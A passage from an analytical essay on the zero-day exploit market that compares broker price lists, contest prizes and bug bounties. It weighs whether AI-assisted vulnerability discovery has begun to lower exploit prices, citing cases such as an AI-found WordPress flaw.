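| Microsoft Exchange | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |

The router ratio is less certain than it appears in TrendAI's summary, because a $50,000 offer is nearly 17 times the smallest prize. The phone ratio depends on whether the prize requires a zero-click attack, which is what Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million for. If a one-click attack could win the prize, the better comparison is with Crowdfense's one-click offers of $2 million to $3.5 million, which are 8 to 23 times the prize. The ratio also depends on which prize is used. Meta put up $1 million for a zero-click WhatsApp exploit at the October 2025 contest, according to Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own* (2025). Crowdfense's $5 million offer for an Android chain that arrives through WhatsApp or a similar service is only five times that.

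Contest prizes were actually paid, but they are not sale prices either. The organisers and sponsors set them in advance, and contestants also compete for public recognition. After the contest, the organisers give the flaws to the software makers, who have 90 days to fix them before the details become public (TrendAI, 2026). As with a bug bounty, the winner's payment does not depend on how long the exploit keeps working. A ratio of 20 or 40 could therefore reflect the value of secrecy, the cost of months of support, a modest prize budget or an exaggerated offer, and the ratio alone can't show which.

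### Smeets's doubt and the sellers' answer

Max Smeets, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, doubts that the lists reveal much about payments. "It's hard to know what they pay and what they are able to sell," he told Tech Monitor (2022). He argued that brokers must appear to have great buying power to attract researchers and great selling power to attract clients. He pointed to Hacking Team, which had trouble both finding zero-days to buy and selling them.

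Brokers answer that the price depends on the exploit. When Zerodium's top phone offer was $2 million, it said its payouts ranged from $2,000 to $2 million per submission, according to Security Affairs. That answer is reasonable, but it means accepting much of Smeets's point, since almost any payment would fit a range that wide. Although Dowd doubted "up to" prices, he had predicted since about 2018 that full chains would become scarcer as phones improved their defences, and that their price would rise to $10 million or more.

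### Which sales become public

Sales become known through leaks, prosecutions, press investigations and participants' accounts, and the known sales are unlikely to be typical. Many exploit developers sold only to governments, so they would not deal with Hacking Team, a private company. Its suppliers were mostly small, and the established ones tended to offer it overpriced or second-rate goods. Its emails therefore probably show the cheaper end of the market. The Williams prices are public because he stole what he sold. Legal sales of phone chains by established developers to intelligence agencies would normally stay secret, and these are the sales most likely to reach the list prices.

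Sales records also omit exploits that nobody buys. Tsyrklevich noted that many of the exploits brokers offer never sell, so the records overstate what a researcher can expect to earn from an average exploit. These two biases work in opposite directions, and neither can be estimated well. The latest sale with a known price is the one Williams agreed to in June 2025, so the records cannot show whether sale prices have changed since.

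## Whether AI has lowered exploit prices

No published price list shows a fall that AI clearly caused. The one reported cut that AI might have caused, Operation Zero's, has more likely explanations. But the last dated readings of the lists are from the spring of 2026, and AI became much better and cheaper at finding flaws that summer. Prices may have started to fall without the lists showing it.

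### What a fall caused by AI would look like

If AI were lowering prices, several brokers should be cutting their offers. A single broker may cut an offer because it has lost a customer or already holds enough exploits of that kind, but cheaper discovery would affect every buyer.

If AI is lowering exploit prices, prices should fall first for exploits in open-source software, because AI models are good at reading source code and anyone can download it. WordPress, Linux, Firefox and most of Chrome are open source. Full exploit chains for phones should hold their value longer, because they need several flaws and a lot of engineering.

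Finally, a price drop should have no other obvious cause, since brokers changed their offers sharply long before AI could have mattered. Zerodium's 2019 cut and 2020 pause are two examples. In April 2021, it temporarily tripled its WordPress offer from the usual $100,000 to $300,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offering $300,000 for WordPress Exploits*. If the offer then returned to normal, it fell by two thirds for reasons unrelated to AI.

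### The offers in 2025 and 2026

The offers made through 2025 do not fit this pattern. Crowdfense kept its 2024 phone prices, and Advanced Security Solutions entered the market with a $20 million offer. Operation Zero may be the exception, since it reportedly cut its phone offer from $20 million to $2.5 million in August 2025.

The evidence for that cut is weak, and even if it happened, AI is an unlikely cause. The offer was for full phone chains, which should be among the last exploits to lose value. AI systems could already find individual flaws in 2025, but that is far short of building a phone chain. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) reports that in that year's final of a US government contest for automated bug finding, seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 previously unknown ones. Zelenyuk had warned in 2023 that the $20 million offer might be temporary, so the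 company may have just ended a promotion.

The US sanctions of February 2026 could also explain any price cut Operation Zero made that year. Underhill (2026), in *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Brokerage*, saw them as a sign of a tougher stance against the whole trade. The sanctions also make it riskier for researchers abroad to deal with the company.

Crowdfense's list is a better test for 2026. If AI were lowering prices, the list's offer for a desktop Chrome exploit should have been one of the first to fall, because most of Chrome's code is public. In April it was still $1.5 million. Around May, the news site ForkLog found that the list's maximum offers for phone exploits were the same as in 2024.

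These readings came too early to settle much. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test in which the security company had seven publicly available AI models look for a serious flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw could not be found this way in May 2026, but finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September. Xint already knew the flaw was there, which makes a search much easier than looking through a whole browser for something unknown. Still, a tenfold fall in two months suggests that an offer last checked in April is weak evidence about the market in the autumn.

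### The WordPress case

In April 2026, according to TrendAI, Crowdfense was offering $500,000 for an exploit that achieves remote code execution on WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. In July, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find one. The automated work took just over ten hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. Kues writes in Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) that the work used half of a week's allowance on a $200 subscription, or about $25.

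Crowdfense's offer was 20,000 times that sum, but the $25 is the cost of one successful search and excludes any that failed. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* discusses a similar figure from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost less than $50. That run was one of a thousand, which together cost just under $20,000 and found several dozen other flaws. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. It is also unclear how many people have spent $25 on WordPress and found nothing.

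The $25 also leaves out human work. Kues spent the next day working out what the model had done and writing a report for WordPress. The Bugonomics paper assumes that an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour, so an eight-hour day would add $800 to $2,000. A broker's customers would expect further testing, and probably support after the sale.

Even with these corrections, the cost of finding a WordPress exploit has almost certainly fallen a great deal. If only one search in a hundred succeeded, an exploit would cost $2,500 in subscription fees and perhaps $2,000 in labour, which is still less than 1% of Crowdfense's offer.

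An exploit can be cheap to find and still sell for a high price. The Bugonomics paper treats price as depending on how useful the exploit is to the buyer, how scarce and exclusive it is, the legal risk, and the alternatives. The first person to find a WordPress exploit for $25 could still ask Crowdfense for $500,000. The price would fall only when enough other people had similar exploits to sell.

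Kues reported the flaw instead of selling it, so his case doesn't show whether a broker would have paid that price. WordPress released a fix on 17 July and, unusually, forced sites to update. Over the following weekend two other teams, Calif and Hacktron, independently reproduced the exploit. If a broker had bought it the week before, it would have had little resale value left.

There is also little sign that WordPress exploits became plentiful. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* on a study of zero-day advertisements on underground forums from January to October 2026, by the Russian security company BI.ZONE. WordPress accounted for 15% of the offers, but almost all of these were for plugins, which are add-ons by other developers. Only one was for a flaw in WordPress itself, the kind Kues found.

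Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) reports that a forum seller had asked $105,000 for an exploit of that kind in May. That is about a fifth of Crowdfense's offer, but it was only an asking price, and the exploit may not have worked. A seller with a working exploit would have had good reason to try Crowdfense first.

It is unclear whether Crowdfense changed its prices in response to Kues's discovery. TrendAI consulted Crowdfense's price list more than three months before the discovery. Searchlight Cyber still gave the brokers' price as $500,000 on 20 July, but that was only three days after the fix.

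### How AI can push prices both ways

Buyers pay for access over time, so an exploit is worth less if it is likely to stop working soon. A simple formula illustrates the effect:

value = yearly benefit / (discount rate + yearly chance that the flaw is found or fixed)

The discount rate is how much less a buyer values a benefit for each year of waiting. The chance term is strictly a rate, so a value of 1 means the exploit lasts one year on average, not that it is certain to fail within a year. The table is illustrative and assumes a benefit of $2 million a year and a discount rate of 10%.

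| Chance term | Average life | Value of one exploit | Average yearly cost of replacements at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6.7 years | $8 million | $1.2 million |
| 1 | 1 year | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |

The first rate comes from a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. According to Ellis, it found that zero-days typically lasted about 6.9 years. If that is the average, the yearly rate is 1/6.9, or about 0.15. Ellis thinks 6.9 years is almost certainly too long for 2026. The study also estimated a chance of only 5.7% a year that someone else would find the same flaw, so AI would have to raise that chance many times over to produce the second row.

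There is some evidence of such an increase. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew only roughly what a flaw concerned, but whose AI agents found it before the public fix was available. A rumour about a flaw can therefore be enough for someone else to find it.

In the illustration, the value of an exploit falls by 77%, but a buyer who wants uninterrupted access spends about 50% more each year because exploits need replacing much more often. If only a few developers can supply replacements, they can bargain for a price closer to the full value. The yearly benefit of an exploit may also rise, because if AI helps software makers close the easier ways into a phone, the remaining exploits become more useful to an intelligence agency. An exploit that lasted one year would be worth $8 million again if the yearly benefit rose from $2 million to $8.8 million.

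The effect also depends on how long the exploit would have lasted without AI. Zapparoli Manzoni said that important classes of phone exploit lasted only three to six months. A four-month life corresponds to a chance term of 3, and raising that by the same 0.85 as in the table would lower the exploit's value by only 22%. AI should therefore lower the value of exploits that buyers once expected to keep for years more than that of phone exploits that were always short-lived.

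### Whether scarcity is ending

Geenens (2026), in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*, argues that AI is undermining the scarcity on which the market depends. When several parties can search the same code at machine speed, a flaw that once stayed secret for months may be found much sooner, so whoever holds it has reason to use it quickly. Geenens works for Radware, which sells defences against such attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) supports part of this argument. It found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws, which is evidence about supply but not about prices.

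Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, a New York offensive security firm, describes the change from the sellers' side in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026). A "half-day" is an exploit for a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about, in code that AI models search constantly. Buyers have to assume it will not last long and that a rival may already have it. Some may also believe they can produce their own exploits with AI. D'Antoine still thinks it would be foolish to treat half-days as worthless, and expects volatility more than a steady fall, with the market swinging quickly between too many exploits and too few.

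Others expect the market to split. Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that a flaw anyone can find with one simple request to a public model has almost no exclusive value, while exploits that only one party can find keep or gain value. Vlcek's company, AISLE, has an interest in this conclusion because it sells an AI system that it says finds flaws other tools miss.

Vlcek cites a rise in top prices from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million today. The first figure is Zerodium's offer for an iPhone exploit, the second is its offer for an Android exploit, and the latest are Crowdfense's offers, so the comparison exaggerates the increase. Most of the rise also came before AI could find serious flaws cheaply, so it can't show that hard exploits have kept their value since then.

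The Bugonomics paper also predicts a split, but with defenders gaining the most. Software makers can use AI to find and fix flaws throughout their own code, whereas an attacker still has to turn a flaw into a reliable exploit. Mythos Preview, for example, identified 271 flaws for Firefox 150, according to Mozilla, which rated 180 of them highly severe. Some of the paper's authors work for security companies too.

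Early in 2026, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to build browser exploits with a model. Two succeeded, and only in a test version of Firefox that lacked some of its normal protections. The Bugonomics paper uses this result to show how far a flaw is from a usable exploit. But the gap is narrowing, since only months later Kues's model built a working attack on an ordinary installation of WordPress. Kues said that no researcher could have completed it in ten hours without AI.

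The split therefore describes the market in mid-2026 reasonably well, but hard exploits may not stay expensive, because an exploit can move from the expensive group to the cheap one when a better model comes out. Vlcek accepts that the boundary moves, but expects each new model to uncover more flaws that only a few can find. His expectation depends on developers continuing to find such flaws faster than other people with AI catch up.

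Ellis adds that secret exploits may survive longer than the speed of discovery suggests, because fixes still have to reach people's devices. AI can help a software maker find a flaw days earlier, but delivering the fix has barely become faster.

### What software makers pay

Bug bounties would also change if flaws became easier to find. In October 2025 Apple announced that it was raising its top award, for a zero-click chain, from $1 million to $2 million, and its award for a one-click chain from $250,000 to $1 million. Bonuses can take the maximum above $5 million. The change raised Apple's top award from 14–20% of Crowdfense's offer for a comparable exploit to 29–40%.

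Apple's stated reasons were that new defences had made iPhone exploits harder and slower to develop, and that it wanted research into attacks like those of commercial spyware companies. It did not mention AI. It also reduced awards for kinds of attack it rarely sees in practice, and said it would favour working exploits over theoretical flaws.

In 2026 Google revised its rewards for Android and Chrome to favour the reports it finds most valuable in the AI era, according to the Bugonomics paper. Bugonomics predicts that bounty programmes will pay less for a suspected flaw and more for a report that proves the flaw matters and helps to fix it. Google's total payments had already risen by more than 40% in 2025, to over $17 million, but this does not show that Google paid more for each flaw, because researchers may only have reported more of them.

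These changes fit the idea that raw findings are losing value while complete exploits are not. But a software maker can also raise an award to compete with brokers.

### Why an unchanged list is weak evidence

Crowdfense's unchanged offers would be stronger evidence of stable prices if the company updated its list regularly. But it left its 2019 list in place until 2024, so offers that have stayed the same since 2024 may only mean that nobody has revised the list.

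A broker can also pay less without changing its list. If ten researchers brought Crowdfense WordPress exploits in one month, it could buy the best for $100,000 and reject the rest while still advertising $500,000. When Operation Zero announced its Telegram offers, it said prices depended on an exploit's limitations and the access it gave, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Firm Offers $4 Million for Telegram Exploits*. Zerodium's 2020 pause likewise left its top iPhone offer unchanged.

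Brokers have little reason to publish a price cut, because a high offer attracts researchers with unusually good exploits and the broker can negotiate lower prices privately with everyone else.

With Zerodium gone, there are also fewer lists that could show a fall in prices. Of the three original brokers, only Crowdfense had both a long-standing list that observers could still consult in 2026 and no sanctions complicating its offers. Even if AI had lowered prices everywhere, observers would now struggle to find cuts at several brokers.
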